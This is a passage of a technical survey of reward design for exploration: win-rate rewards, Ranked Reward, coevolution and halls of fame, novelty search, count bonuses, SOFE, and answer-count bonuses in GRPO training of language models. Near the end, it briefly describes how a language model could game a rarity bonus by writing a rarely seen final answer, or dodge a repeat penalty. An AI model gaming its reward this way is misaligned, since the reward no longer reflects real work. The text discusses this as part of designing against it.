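| Best | 10.0 | 10.5 |

Both policies make the best answer about ten times as likely. The k = 1 policy does this by nearly eliminating the weaker answers. With k = 4, even the worst answer keeps half of its original probability, because a bad attempt has little effect on the reward when only the best of four counts.

Matrenok and colleagues tested the reshaped win rate on a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote programs, training it on LeetCode problems and evaluating it on a harder set. Training with k = 1 usually gave the largest gain for a single attempt, but the starting model did as well when both could make many attempts. Training with k = 2 or k = 4 gave slightly worse results on a single attempt but better results over many. The method also worked when training drew only one new answer per prompt, because the bank supplied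 the comparison. They acknowledge that the formula is only approximate when there are ties, which are common in test results.

The experiment shows that, with the same bank, the reward can either sharpen the model or preserve more of its range, depending on how the designer converts win rates into rewards.

### The learner's own recent results

Ranked Reward, the 2018 bin-packing method, gives the agent +1 if its score beats a given percentile of its last 250 scores and −1 if it falls short. Laterre and colleagues had the agent play 50 games per training round, so this threshold reflected only the last five rounds.

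Discarding magnitudes was useful in their experiments because the best raw scores were so close together. The raw score was the size of a perfect bin divided by the size of the agent's bin. A perfect packing scored 1, and the next best possible score was about 0.96, so an agent trained on raw scores had trouble telling perfect packings from nearly perfect ones. Once the threshold reached 0.96, a perfect packing always received +1, while a packing that scored 0.96 received +1 or −1 at random, for an average of 0. Widening small gaps this way would be harmful with a noisy reward model, but these scores were exact.

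The percentile determines how hard it is to win. At the 50th percentile, half of recent games count as wins, including many mediocre ones. At the 90th, wins are so rare that the agent gets little guidance at first. The 75th gave the best training results on problems with ten items, and the agent learned faster with any of the three thresholds than with raw scores.

The advantage was less consistent when Laterre and colleagues tested the trained networks without the search procedure used to choose moves. On three-dimensional problems with ten items, the network trained on raw scores averaged 0.807 and the one trained with the 75th percentile averaged 0.903. On two-dimensional problems, the 75th-percentile network did worse than the raw-score network at every size, averaging 0.926 against 0.938 with ten items. The 50th percentile did at least as well as raw scores in both settings, so a threshold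 chosen for fast training was not the best choice for the finished network.

The special treatment of perfect packings also depends on how Laterre and colleagues made the problems. They made each one by cutting up a square or a cube, so a score of 1 was always possible. In most practical problems, the best packing leaves gaps and nobody knows its score in advance. An agent that always found the best packing would then tie with its own threshold and receive random rewards.

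A moving threshold also means that the reward can't be used to measure progress. With the 75th percentile, about a quarter of games count as wins whether the agent is improving, staying the same or slowly getting worse, because the threshold rises and falls with its performance. Laterre and colleagues could still check the raw score, but when the only score is a win over an opponent, there may be no other measure of progress.

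### Opponents that also learn

In competitive coevolution, two populations evolve together, and each individual's reward depends on how well it does against members of the other population. The method suits tasks such as games, where an absolute score is hard to define. Like self-play, it provides opponents that improve with the learner. In the best case, each improvement on one side forces an improvement on the other, as in an arms race.

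The rewards can't show whether an arms race is happening. If both sides improve at the same rate, their win rates stay flat, just as they would if neither side improved. A rising win rate may mean only that the opponents got worse. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

Populations can also cycle through the same strategies. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe a cycle of four strategies. Predators use A, which works against the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which works against A, and the predators respond with D, which works against C. But B works against D, so the prey return to B and the predators to A, even though each switch earned a higher reward for the side that made it.

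Forgetting makes such cycles possible. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, give the example of a robot that learns to avoid collisions by dodging left. When its opponent starts moving left too, the robot evolves to dodge right instead. If the opponent later moves right, the robot can't avoid it because it has lost the ability to dodge left. Keeping that ability earned no reward while the current opponents didn't require it.

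A contest can also become so one-sided that every strategy gets the same result and neither population learns anything. Researchers call this disengagement.

### Keeping old opponents

The standard defence against forgetting is a hall of fame, which stores the best individual from each generation as a future opponent. A learner earns reward by beating these stored opponents, rather than by differing from archived behaviours as in novelty search. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) traces the hall of fame to work by Rosin and Belew in the 1990s.

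Rosin and Belew also introduced competitive fitness sharing, in which each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the individuals that beat it. If ten individuals beat the same opponent, each gets a tenth of a point, while the only individual to beat an opponent gets the whole point. This protects unusual skills that a simple count of wins would undervalue.

However, old opponents can come to determine most of the reward. If each individual plays the whole hall of fame, after 1,000 generations the newest opponent accounts for about a thousandth of the result. Simione and Nolfi cite a 1998 experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which robots trained this way adapted to the particular opponents in the hall of fame. They got steadily better against those opponents but ended up less effective than robots trained without a hall of fame.

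Stanley and Miikkulainen limited this problem by sampling opponents. In their robot duels, each neural network played four current champions from different species and eight random picks from the hall of fame, so current opponents made up a third of its games however large the hall of fame became.

Training against randomly generated opponents also avoids overfitting to a fixed collection. But random opponents never get stronger, so, as with a fixed bank, a learner that beats nearly all of them has little left to learn from them. Simione and Nolfi note that, in research on the board game Othello, random opponents produced much weaker players than a small archive that admitted only players able to beat all its members.

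### Measuring progress from outside

Since the rewards don't show whether the population is progressing, researchers measure progress with separate contests that aren't used in training. In a master tournament, the champion of each generation plays the champions of all other generations, including later ones. If later champions do better against the whole field than earlier ones, the population has made progress.

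Stanley and Miikkulainen object that a master tournament counts wins without showing who beat whom. A strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents might still lose to one that beats 498. They propose a dominance tournament, which keeps a list that starts with the first generation's champion and adds a later champion only if it beats every strategy already listed. They decide each comparison over 288 games with different arrangements of food. The list can't contain cycles, because a strategy that beats the newest member but loses to an older one isn't added.

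The dominance tournament also needs fewer comparisons. Five hundred champions form 124,750 pairs, but a new champion has to play only the strategies on the list, and can stop at its first loss. In 13 runs of 500 generations, Stanley and Miikkulainen found 11 to 19 dominant strategies per run, with an average of 15. The list gives clear evidence of progress within a run, but I would not use it to choose the best strategy, because a newcomer that narrowly loses to one old champion stays off the list even if it does better against everyone else.

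Simione and Nolfi used a master tournament to test a method for preventing cycles. They evolved 80 simulated predator robots and 80 simulated prey robots for 150,000 generations, and repeated the experiment five times. Predators scored higher for catching prey quickly, and prey for avoiding capture.

Their method treats overfitting to current opponents much as machine learning treats overfitting to training data. In each phase, ten robots evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents, while the other 70 opponents are held out. The program then tests the 80 original robots and the ten evolved ones against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80. A change that exploits a weakness in the ten training opponents but fails against the rest is discarded. The full version also picks training opponents that differ in which strategies work against them, and gives more credit for success against strong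 opponents. A simplified version omits both features. In the control version, every robot evolves against all 80 opponents.

The rewards in the full version were a misleading measure of the predators' progress. The predators improved over the course of evolution, but their average score against current prey fell because the prey improved more. In the first run, predators from the last generation scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, compared with 0.25 against prey of their own time.

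Robots in the full version also got better against opponents they had never met. Against opponents from the final generation, predators improved significantly until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. The figures for the simplified version were similar, at 90,000 and 110,000. Robots in the control version made no lasting progress, even against their own ancestors. When Simione and Nolfi matched final robots from different versions, those from the full version did better against opponents from the other two versions than against those from their own.

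The control comparison is good evidence that holding opponents back helps, since the control robots faced more opponents in each generation and still failed to progress. Why it helps is less certain. At most ten new robots could join a population of 80 in each phase, so older strategies may have survived for a long time, and the population may have served as its own hall of fame. With only five repetitions, the exact generation at which progress stopped is also uncertain. The "future" opponents all came from the same experiments, so the results don't show how the robots would do against opponents designed or evolved in other ways.

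## Novelty search: rewarding distance from past behaviour

Novelty search rewards an individual for behaving differently from past individuals, whereas a hall of fame rewards it for beating them. In the pure form of novelty search, the reward does not depend on how well the individual performs the task. Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in 2008 and gave the standard account of it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

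### Scoring a behaviour

The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what an individual did. For a robot in a maze, the two coordinates of its final position may be enough. Novelty search compares these numbers and ignores the genome, the set of parameters that mutation alters. Many different neural networks will drive a robot into the same corner, and novelty search treats their behaviour as the same.

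In each generation, the program mutates the current population to produce offspring, runs them and records their behaviour. It then gives each individual x the novelty score

ρ(x) = (d_1 + … + d_k) / k

where d_1 to d_k are the distances from x's behaviour to its k nearest neighbours in the current population and the archive. The most novel individuals become the parents of the next generation. Lehman and Stanley add an individual to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. The program also checks whether anyone has reached the goal, but only to decide when to stop.

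Suppose a single number describes each behaviour, and k = 2.

| Stored behaviours | Behaviour to score | Distances to the two nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 6, 7, 8 (current population only) | 0 | 6 and 7 | 6.5 |

The behaviour at 6 earns 4.5 when it is new and 0.5 once the archive holds others like it. In the last row, there is no archive and the population has moved on to 6, 7 and 8, so a return to 0 earns 6.5, more than the first discovery of 6 earned.

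Lehman and Stanley's experiments used squared distances. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) points out that a squared distance is not a metric in the mathematical sense. Squaring can also change which individual scores highest, because it gives more weight to distant neighbours. For example, a behaviour with neighbours at distances 1 and 5 has a mean distance of 3, so it scores lower than one whose neighbours are both at 3.5. With squared distances, the first behaviour scores higher, because its mean is 13 and the other's is 12.25.

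### Deception

Lehman and Stanley designed the method for deceptive problems, in which following the score leads the search away from the solution. Their example is a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and the way out is to push them together first. A score that rewarded distance between the fingers would penalize this necessary step.

Learning to walk is deceptive in the same way. If the score is distance travelled, a robot that throws itself forward and falls may beat one that clumsily attempts its first steps, so evolution keeps improving the fall. Under novelty search, each way of falling earns a reward only while it is new. Once the archive contains several falls, a robot that stays upright a little longer scores higher than one that falls in a familiar way.

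### The maze and walking experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot with six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. A neural network controlled the robot, and an algorithm called NEAT evolved the network, starting with very small networks and gradually adding connections. One version of the experiment rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, measured in a straight line. Another rewarded novelty, using the robot's final position as its behaviour. A third selected parents at random. They ran each version 40 times in each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal.

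| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Average evaluations needed | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, the score was no more useful than random selection. Both methods used only the robot's final position, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But Lehman and Stanley built these mazes to make straight-line distance misleading. A score based on the length of the route through the corridors would not have drawn robots into the dead ends, but the designer would have needed to know the route. The result shows that novelty can beat a misleading score, and Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" in general.

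In their second, harder task, a pair of simulated legs had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. The network controlling the legs had only two inputs, from sensors that detected whether each foot was on the ground. The behaviour description recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second. Across 50 runs, walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for selection for distance walked. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from selection for distance covered 6.8. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

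This comparison is less controlled than the maze comparison, because the novelty score used the whole path and the distance score used only its end. Lehman and Stanley argue that a distance score could not have used the rest of the path without favouring a particular style of walking.

Novelty search does little to refine a solution once it has found one, because a slightly better version of a familiar behaviour earns almost no reward. Combining novelty with a task score can fix this. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) compared several combinations in six mazes. Two were significantly better than novelty alone at finding a solution. One added the two scores with equal weight, and the other treated them as separate objectives and favoured individuals that no other beat on both. The method with separate objectives also explored almost as evenly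 as pure novelty search.

### Choosing k and the archive

The same study varied the number of neighbours counted, k, and what the archive stored. Gomes and colleagues tried six values of k between 1 and 199 with a population of 200. They combined each value with three archive settings: no archive, one that added the six most novel individuals of each generation, and one that added six at random. They ran each combination 30 times in each of the six mazes.

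With every kind of archive, k = 15 was the best value or not significantly worse than the best. The random archive gave the highest success rates and the most even exploration. A possible reason, which Lehman and Stanley had suggested in earlier work, is that storing the most novel individuals immediately lowers the reward in areas the search has only just found and may need to explore further. Varying the number of individuals added per generation from 2 to 14 made no significant difference to success.

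Without an archive, k = 5 solved about as many mazes as the best settings with one. But k = 199 without an archive, which averages the distance to the whole population, did significantly worse than every other version of novelty search in the study. A small example suggests why. Suppose three individuals are at 0 and three are at 10. A new behaviour at 5 is on average 5 away from the six, and so is a new one at 10, so filling the gap earns no extra reward. With k = 2, the behaviour at 5 scores 5 and the one at 10 scores 0.

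An archive can grow without covering a wider range. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a system that evolves recommendations, a language model compares each candidate with its nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is new enough to add. The archive grew throughout the runs, but the average distance between its entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations, probably because new entries filled in the range that the archive already covered.

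### Does the archive prevent cycling?

Researchers usually justify the archive as a way to prevent cycling, in which the search keeps returning to places it has already explored. The reward of 6.5 for returning to 0 shows how cycling could start. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) argues that this account is incomplete, because going back is often useful and a large archive encourages it. Some behaviours can be reached only through a rare mutation from one particular place, so the search may have to visit that place many times.

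Salehi and colleagues demonstrated this with a population of 30 that explored a spiral. Without an archive, the search got stuck on the outer turns for two reasons. Behaviours near the centre are close together in a straight line, however far apart they are along the curve, so they score as less novel. A mutation of a given size also moves an individual further along an outer turn than an inner one. The search covered the whole spiral without an archive only when they removed both biases.

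With an unlimited archive, the search solved the problem even though both biases were still in place. The population moved outwards, then back towards the centre, and kept swinging back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts. Archives of up to 200 entries were too small for the population to return fully, and the search needed more than 1,000 entries to succeed reliably.

The one-dimensional example shows why the population turns back. Suppose the archive holds 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, and the search then adds 5.5 and 6.5. Another behaviour at 6 now scores 0.25, while a return to 0 still scores 0.5 because the archive has fewer entries near 0.

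The two accounts are compatible. An archive lowers the reward wherever the search has been, especially where it has been most often. It therefore removes the large reward for returning to a forgotten place but leaves a small reward for returning to a thinly explored one. How large the archive must be depends on the task. The spiral has only one route between any two points, which makes going back unusually important. In the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries, discarding the oldest, and the search still succeeded in all 40 runs.

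### Measuring cycling, and doing without the archive

Searching a large archive for neighbours is slow, so designers usually limit its size, but then old behaviours can become novel again. *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) replaces the archive with two neural networks that take a behaviour description as input. The first has random weights that never change. After each generation, the second trains to reproduce the first network's output for the behaviours the search has just visited. The novelty score is the squared difference between the two outputs. It is small for familiar behaviours, because the second network has trained on them, and usually larger for unfamiliar ones. The idea comes from exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning.

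The paper also offers a way to measure cycling. Let Q(i, j) be the average novelty of generation i's population under the scoring rule of a later generation j. Then

η(i) = average of Q(i, j) / Q(i, i) over all later generations j

If the scoring rule keeps track of old behaviours, they should become less novel with time, so η should be below 1. In the one-dimensional example, a population at 0, 1 and 2 has an average novelty of 1.33 when its members are compared with one another. If the program later stores only a population at 6, 7 and 8, the old population's average novelty rises to 5.5, so η is about 4.1.

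An average can hide a fall in novelty followed by a rise. A second measure, κ, therefore takes the lowest novelty an old population reaches and counts the later generations in which its novelty is clearly above that minimum.

In a simple maze, neither method showed cycling, and BR-NS took slightly longer to cover the space. The second test used a four-legged robot in a larger maze, with 16 positions along its path as the behaviour description. With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, η stayed below 1 but κ was high, because old behaviours became familiar and then gradually novel again. BR-NS had lower values on both measures and took about a quarter as long to calculate novelty as the largest archive.

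These results are weak evidence that BR-NS explores better. The four-legged robot had only three runs per setting, every method soon found a solution, and the largest archive covered slightly more ground. Both measures also show only whether the score would reward a return to old behaviours, not whether the search did return to them. If the 2022 argument is right, some of those returns would have been useful anyway.

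### Individuals with varied offspring

A moving reference set also affects which individuals survive. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues studied evolvability in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), defining it as the ability to produce offspring that spread evenly over a large part of the behaviour space. To measure it in a maze and in a task where a robot arm pushes a ball, they divided the space of final positions into 2,500 squares. They generated 5,000 mutated offspring from each individual and recorded which squares the offspring reached. These offspring took no part in the evolution.

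Evolvability rose under novelty search and stayed high for 1,000 generations, long after the population had explored the whole space. It was lower when selection was random or based on task score. Another rule rewarded individuals for ending up outside the area already explored. Under that rule, evolvability sometimes rose at first but fell after the population reached the edges, where an individual did best if its offspring stayed there.

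Doncieux and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that which areas are novel keeps changing. As individuals arrive in an area, it becomes less novel and other areas become comparatively novel. A lineage survives only if it can move from one novel area to another within a few generations, which favours individuals whose offspring differ widely from them. Consistent with this, the individuals under novelty search were young and behaved very differently from their parents.

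They tested the explanation by freezing the reference set. After running novelty search for a while, they saved the reference set and restarted with a random population. In one condition, the reference set kept changing, and evolvability quickly recovered. In the other, the program scored every new individual against the saved set, and evolvability stayed low. This is good evidence that a moving reference set causes the effect, but it doesn't show whether the archive or the current population matters more, because the frozen condition stopped both from influencing the score.

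Other researchers, however, have found lower evolvability under novelty search than under a task score, in two-legged walking and in mazes with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that most mutations in those tasks produce a robot that falls or crashes, so few offspring get from one novel area to another. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. One of the studies also used a population of only 25.

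### How much depends on the behaviour description?

Raisbeck and colleagues object that novelty search depends on its user's beliefs. The user decides which differences count, and this choice affects where the search goes, how diverse the results are and how well they perform. This makes it hard to tell how much of a success is due to the algorithm.

Lehman and Stanley's own results support much of this objection. They repeated the hard-maze experiment with several changes to the description or to the space it covered.

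| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None (final position) | Solved in 39 of 40 runs |
| 200 positions along the path, or 400 numbers | No significant loss of performance |
| Final position rounded to one of 16 squares | Solved, but about three times as slowly |
| Only the distance from the goal | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |
| Two outer walls removed | Solved in 5 of 100 runs |

Describing a robot only by its distance from the goal makes a dead end look the same as an equally distant point on the correct route. If the search finds the dead end first, it then gives little reward for exploring the route. Removing the walls lets a robot earn endless rewards by wandering to new places outside the maze, though selection by closeness to the goal did no better there, with 2 successes in 100 runs. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes that novelty search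 can perform poorly when the behaviour space is vast or includes features unrelated to the task, and adds a task score to compensate.

Doncieux and colleagues give a simpler example of a bad description. If the designer describes a maze robot's behaviour by the direction it faces at the end, the robot can produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, propose a more precise rule that two genomes should share a description if their descendants have the same probability of reaching each level of performance. Merging such genomes saves the search from exploring both, but merging genomes with different prospects may cause it to overlook the better one. Their experiments in mazes and an artificial task supported this rule. Nobody can apply it directly to a real problem, however, because calculating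 those probabilities would require knowing the solution already.

The objection is largely right, but it applies to task scores too, and the two methods require different knowledge. Kistemaker and Whiteson point out that the designer of a behaviour description has to know which features matter but not which values of them are good. In the maze, the designer only had to know that position mattered, whereas a useful task score would have required knowing which positions were on the way to the goal.

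### Is it only random search?

A second objection is that novelty search might amount to elaborate guessing. *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) argues that, in the long run, the method behaves like uniform random search over behaviours.

But a program can only sample genomes, not behaviours, and the relation between the two is complicated. Suppose 99% of random networks drive a robot into the nearest wall. Random search over genomes would end 99% of its evaluations at that wall, whereas uniform search over behaviours would end there only in proportion to the wall's small area. The difference can be large, as in the hard maze, where random selection succeeded in 4 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39.

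The result does explain why the method fails in very large spaces. A search that samples behaviours uniformly takes 100 attempts on average to find a solution that occupies 1% of the space. If the space becomes 100 times larger and the solution stays the same size, the search takes 10,000 attempts. In one of the mazes that Gomes and colleagues used, 99.5% of the reachable space was irrelevant to the goal.

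A description with many numbers does not always create this problem. 400 numbers can describe an enormous range of paths, but walls and the robot's mechanics rule out most of them. Lehman and Stanley also think NEAT helped, because it starts with small networks and so tends to produce simple paths before erratic ones.

### Measuring distance only to better solutions

Quality-diversity search looks for a varied collection of solutions that are each good for their kind. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides the behaviour space into a grid and keeps the highest-scoring solution in each cell. The designer has to set the limits of the grid in advance, and some cells may correspond to behaviours that no solution can produce. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of measurements, and dividing each of ten measurements into ten intervals gives ten billion cells.

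*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) does without a grid by comparing each solution only with those in the population that perform better. A solution's score is its average distance to the k nearest of these. A solution that no other outperforms gets an infinite score, so it always survives. The rest can raise their scores by performing better or by moving away from better solutions.

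In the example below, k = 2 and a single number describes each behaviour.

| Solution | Behaviour | Performance | Ordinary novelty | Dominated novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 3.5 | infinite |
| B | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| D | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Ordinary novelty gives the best and worst solutions the same score. Dominated novelty protects A and ranks C above D, because C is the better of the two at that end of the space. But if only three can survive, it discards B, the second-best performer, because B is too similar to A. Only the order of performance matters, as with rank-based rewards, so C would keep its score even if its performance fell from 3 to 2.1.

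Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared the method with MAP-Elites and two alternatives that don't use a fixed grid, running each 10 times. They measured each method's coverage of the behaviour space and a score that combined coverage with performance. On three tasks with simulated walking robots, the new method beat both alternatives on both measures. It also beat MAP-Elites on two of the tasks, where some behaviours were impossible and part of the grid could not be filled. On the third, where the grid suited the space, the new method and MAP-Elites did about equally well.

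In a maze, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues described each robot by a varying number of positions along its path. The new method beat MAP-Elites however many positions were used, and usually beat the other two methods. It also did best when a neural network learned the behaviour description during the search, so that the limits of the space were unknown in advance. They say the method has no hard-to-tune parameters, although the designer still has to choose k.

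*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) independently compared Dominated Novelty Search with a growing archive in three adversarial games, including Pong. It covered significantly more behaviours for one side in each of two games, but the growing archive produced significantly stronger players in Pong and for one side of another game. We would expect this loss of quality from the example, since Dominated Novelty Search can discard a strong solution for being close to a slightly stronger one.

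The method is most useful when the behaviour space keeps changing. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses it to select language models from an evolving population, and describes each model by a list of its skills. The list grows whenever the system adds a task, so a fixed grid would soon be out of date. The system can still calculate each model's distance from the models that perform better.

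## Rarity bonuses that change as training proceeds

A count bonus depends only on how many times a place has been visited, whereas novelty search measures how far a behaviour is from its neighbours. The usual bonus for the Nth visit to a place is β/√N, so with β = 1 it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. An agent that visits one place a hundred times earns 18.6 in total, compared with 100 for visiting a hundred places once each.

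The square root comes from the statistics of averaging. If each visit gives a noisy reading of how good a place is, the average of N readings typically has an error proportional to 1/√N. The bonus represents how much better the place might be than its average so far. Methods that add such a term are called upper confidence bound (UCB) methods.

### Stored values chase a moving target

The shrinking bonus causes problems for agents that store estimates of future reward. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate for each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest one. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it just received plus its estimate for the new situation.

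Suppose the bonus is the only reward in a place, the stored estimate is 1 after the first visit, and each later visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest bonus. After four visits the bonus is 0.50, but the estimate is still 0.89. After ten visits the bonus is 0.32 and the estimate is 0.64. The estimate catches up only once the bonus has almost stopped changing. Until then, the estimates for neighbouring places are also too high, because they include this outdated value.

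Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that old bonuses left in the estimates make agents explore too much, sometimes by moving back and forth between neighbouring places. They instead store separate estimates for the task reward and the exploration reward, and add them only when the agent chooses an action. They tested this in a small grid world where a taxi has to fetch and deliver a passenger, using a penalty for repeated actions as the exploration reward. Exploration stopped once an agent had passed five test episodes in a row, which took 111 episodes on average with separate estimates and 242 with a single mixed estimate. The mixed estimate still contained old exploration rewards, which could not be switched off. After exploration stopped, agents with separate estimates scored 0.08 on average and the others scored −33.26, though results varied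 widely between runs.

Separate estimates give the task a fixed target, but the exploration estimate still chases a moving one.

### Adding the counts to the state

Creus Castanyer and colleagues removed the drift itself with Stationary Objectives For Exploration (SOFE), which adds the table of visit counts to the agent's observations. The reward for entering a given square still falls during training, but the reward for entering a square with exactly three earlier visits is always 0.5. The counts also change predictably, because each step adds one to the count of the square the agent enters.

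In mazes of 32 by 32 squares with no goal, agents that received the counts generally covered more ground than agents with the same bonus and no counts. In a harder test, one maze had a goal, and the agent received no task reward until it completed a sequence of 75 coordinated moves. Three of the algorithms tested came close to the best possible result only with SOFE. One of the three used a network with memory, which could in principle have learned to keep its own counts, but supplying them still helped.

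The researchers also gave trained agents a false table of visit counts that marked every square except one as already visited. The agents headed for the remaining square, which showed that they had learned to use the counts.

The results were mixed on DeepSea, a task in which the agent moves down one row of a grid at each step and has to choose "right" every time to reach the goal. Each move to the right brings a small penalty, so the agent has no early sign that it is on the correct path. The comparison method, DeRL, trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. The table shows average scores when both methods used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. Reaching the goal is worth about 1.

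| Grid size | DeRL | SOFE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

With DQN, SOFE did better on the three larger DeepSea grids, although its scores there had standard deviations of about 0.3. With the two other learning algorithms tested, it scored no more than 0.13 on any of those grids, so the DeepSea results support SOFE only with DQN.

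The main drawback is that the agent has many more situations to learn about. The same square with a different table of counts is now a different situation, and a maze with 1,024 squares has far more possible tables than an agent could ever see. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesize that neural networks generalize across situations better than they follow a drifting reward. The agent also needs a second network to process the counts. Exact counting is impractical when observations are images, so the researchers used an existing method that summarizes past observations in a 512 by 512 matrix. In a set of mazes that changed every episode, an agent trained with that method reached the goal consistently only when it could also see the matrix.

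### What to count in a language model's output

GRPO avoids outdated estimates because it stores none. The trainer calculates the bonus when it scores an answer, so every answer gets the current rate. Deciding what to count is harder. Almost every long text is unique, so counting exact texts would give nearly all of them the full bonus forever.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes this problem in tree search, a method that extends several lines of reasoning and keeps a count for each branch. Branches with different wording keep separate counts even when they follow the same reasoning, which the paper calls "count fragmentation". It proposes a learned pseudo-count, an estimate that is high when a text resembles earlier ones. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other substitutes for exact counts, including distances between numerical representations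 of the texts and the prediction errors of a second network, as in BR-NS.

For maths questions, a simpler solution is to count final answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even in a large sample, so the counts fit in a small table.

### How lost variety spreads

Song and colleagues began by measuring how ordinary GRPO affects the variety of a model's answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on an easy set of 7,500 maths questions and a medium set of 3,840. They compared all the answers sampled during training with an equal number sampled from the original model.

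The model being trained solved questions faster at first, but the original model eventually solved more and gave a wider range of answers, even to questions that remained unsolved.

This is surprising because GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, so training on unsolved questions alone could not make the model fall behind the original on them. Training on solved questions causes the decline, because the same parameters produce the answers to every question. When training concentrates the model on one answer to each solved question, its answers to unsolved questions also become less varied. Song and colleagues call this the "transfer of diversity degradation".

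### A bonus for rarely seen answers

To counter the narrowing, they added this bonus to each answer's advantage:

c × min(1, 1/√N)

Here N is the number of times the model has already given that answer to that question during training, and c is 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. In a group of eight with four correct answers, a correct answer already has an advantage of +1, so the bonus changes little. When all eight are wrong, only the bonus distinguishes them.

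A model could easily exploit this bonus by reasoning its way to 12 as before and then writing 13, or any other number it had rarely given. To prevent this, Song and colleagues masked the final answer during the update, so training could change the probability of the reasoning but not the probability of the answer given that reasoning. The model therefore had to reason differently to get more of the bonus. Masking doesn't guarantee that the new reasoning is good, since a careless mistake can also lead to a rare answer.

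During training, models given the plain bonus consistently solved more of the training questions and tried more answers to the unsolved ones. On maths competition tests, however, the bonus significantly improved results only for Llama trained on the easy set. By the end of training, its pass@1 was 23.3% with the bonus and 21.5% without it. Qwen's pass@1 on the same training set was 37.2% with the bonus and 38.1% without.

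This is probably because UCB suits noisy rewards, where an option that looked bad once may be worth trying again. A maths checker always grades an answer the same way, so one attempt is enough to show that the answer is wrong. Yet the bonus for a wrong answer is still half its maximum after four attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to known wrong answers makes the model worse on new questions, but they didn't test this directly.

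### Subtracting a baseline from the bonus

Their next two versions could discourage familiar answers as well as encourage rare ones. UCB-Mean subtracts the average bonus of an answer's groupmates, so it can still reward a familiar answer if its groupmates are even more familiar. For example, an answer seen 100 times has a bonus of 0.1 before scaling by c. If its groupmates have each appeared 400 times, their bonuses are 0.05, so the answer gets +0.05.

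UCB-Con subtracts a constant instead. With a constant of 0.5, an answer's score is positive while its count is below four, zero at four and negative above four. Song and colleagues used 0.5 for the medium set and 1 for the easy set. Since the bonus before scaling never exceeds 1, the easy-set version never gives a positive score and only penalizes repeats.

In both versions, the trainer sets the bonus to zero for the whole group when every answer in it is correct. GRPO gives these answers zero advantage, so a negative bonus would train the model away from the right answer simply because it was familiar.

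This exception complicates the results. Because subtracting a constant from every answer's reward doesn't change the expected update, subtracting 0.5 from every answer outside the all-correct groups has the same average effect as adding 0.5 to every answer inside them. UCB-Con therefore partly rewards getting a whole group right. This extra reward and lower noise may each explain some of its advantage over the plain bonus, and the experiments don't separate these effects from better exploration.

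### Penalizing repeats within the group

A historical bonus doesn't require a varied group. Eight copies of the least-seen answer would collect the largest possible bonus. Song and colleagues therefore tried a method called Batch, which ignores history and compares answers only with their groupmates:

−(number of groupmates with the same answer) / 8

If five of eight answers are the same, each of those five gets −0.5, and an answer that appears once gets 0. The trainer multiplies this score by c, as before. Giving unique answers a positive bonus instead made no meaningful difference.

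Batch has the opposite weakness. A model could avoid its penalty completely by giving the same eight wrong answers every time it saw a question.

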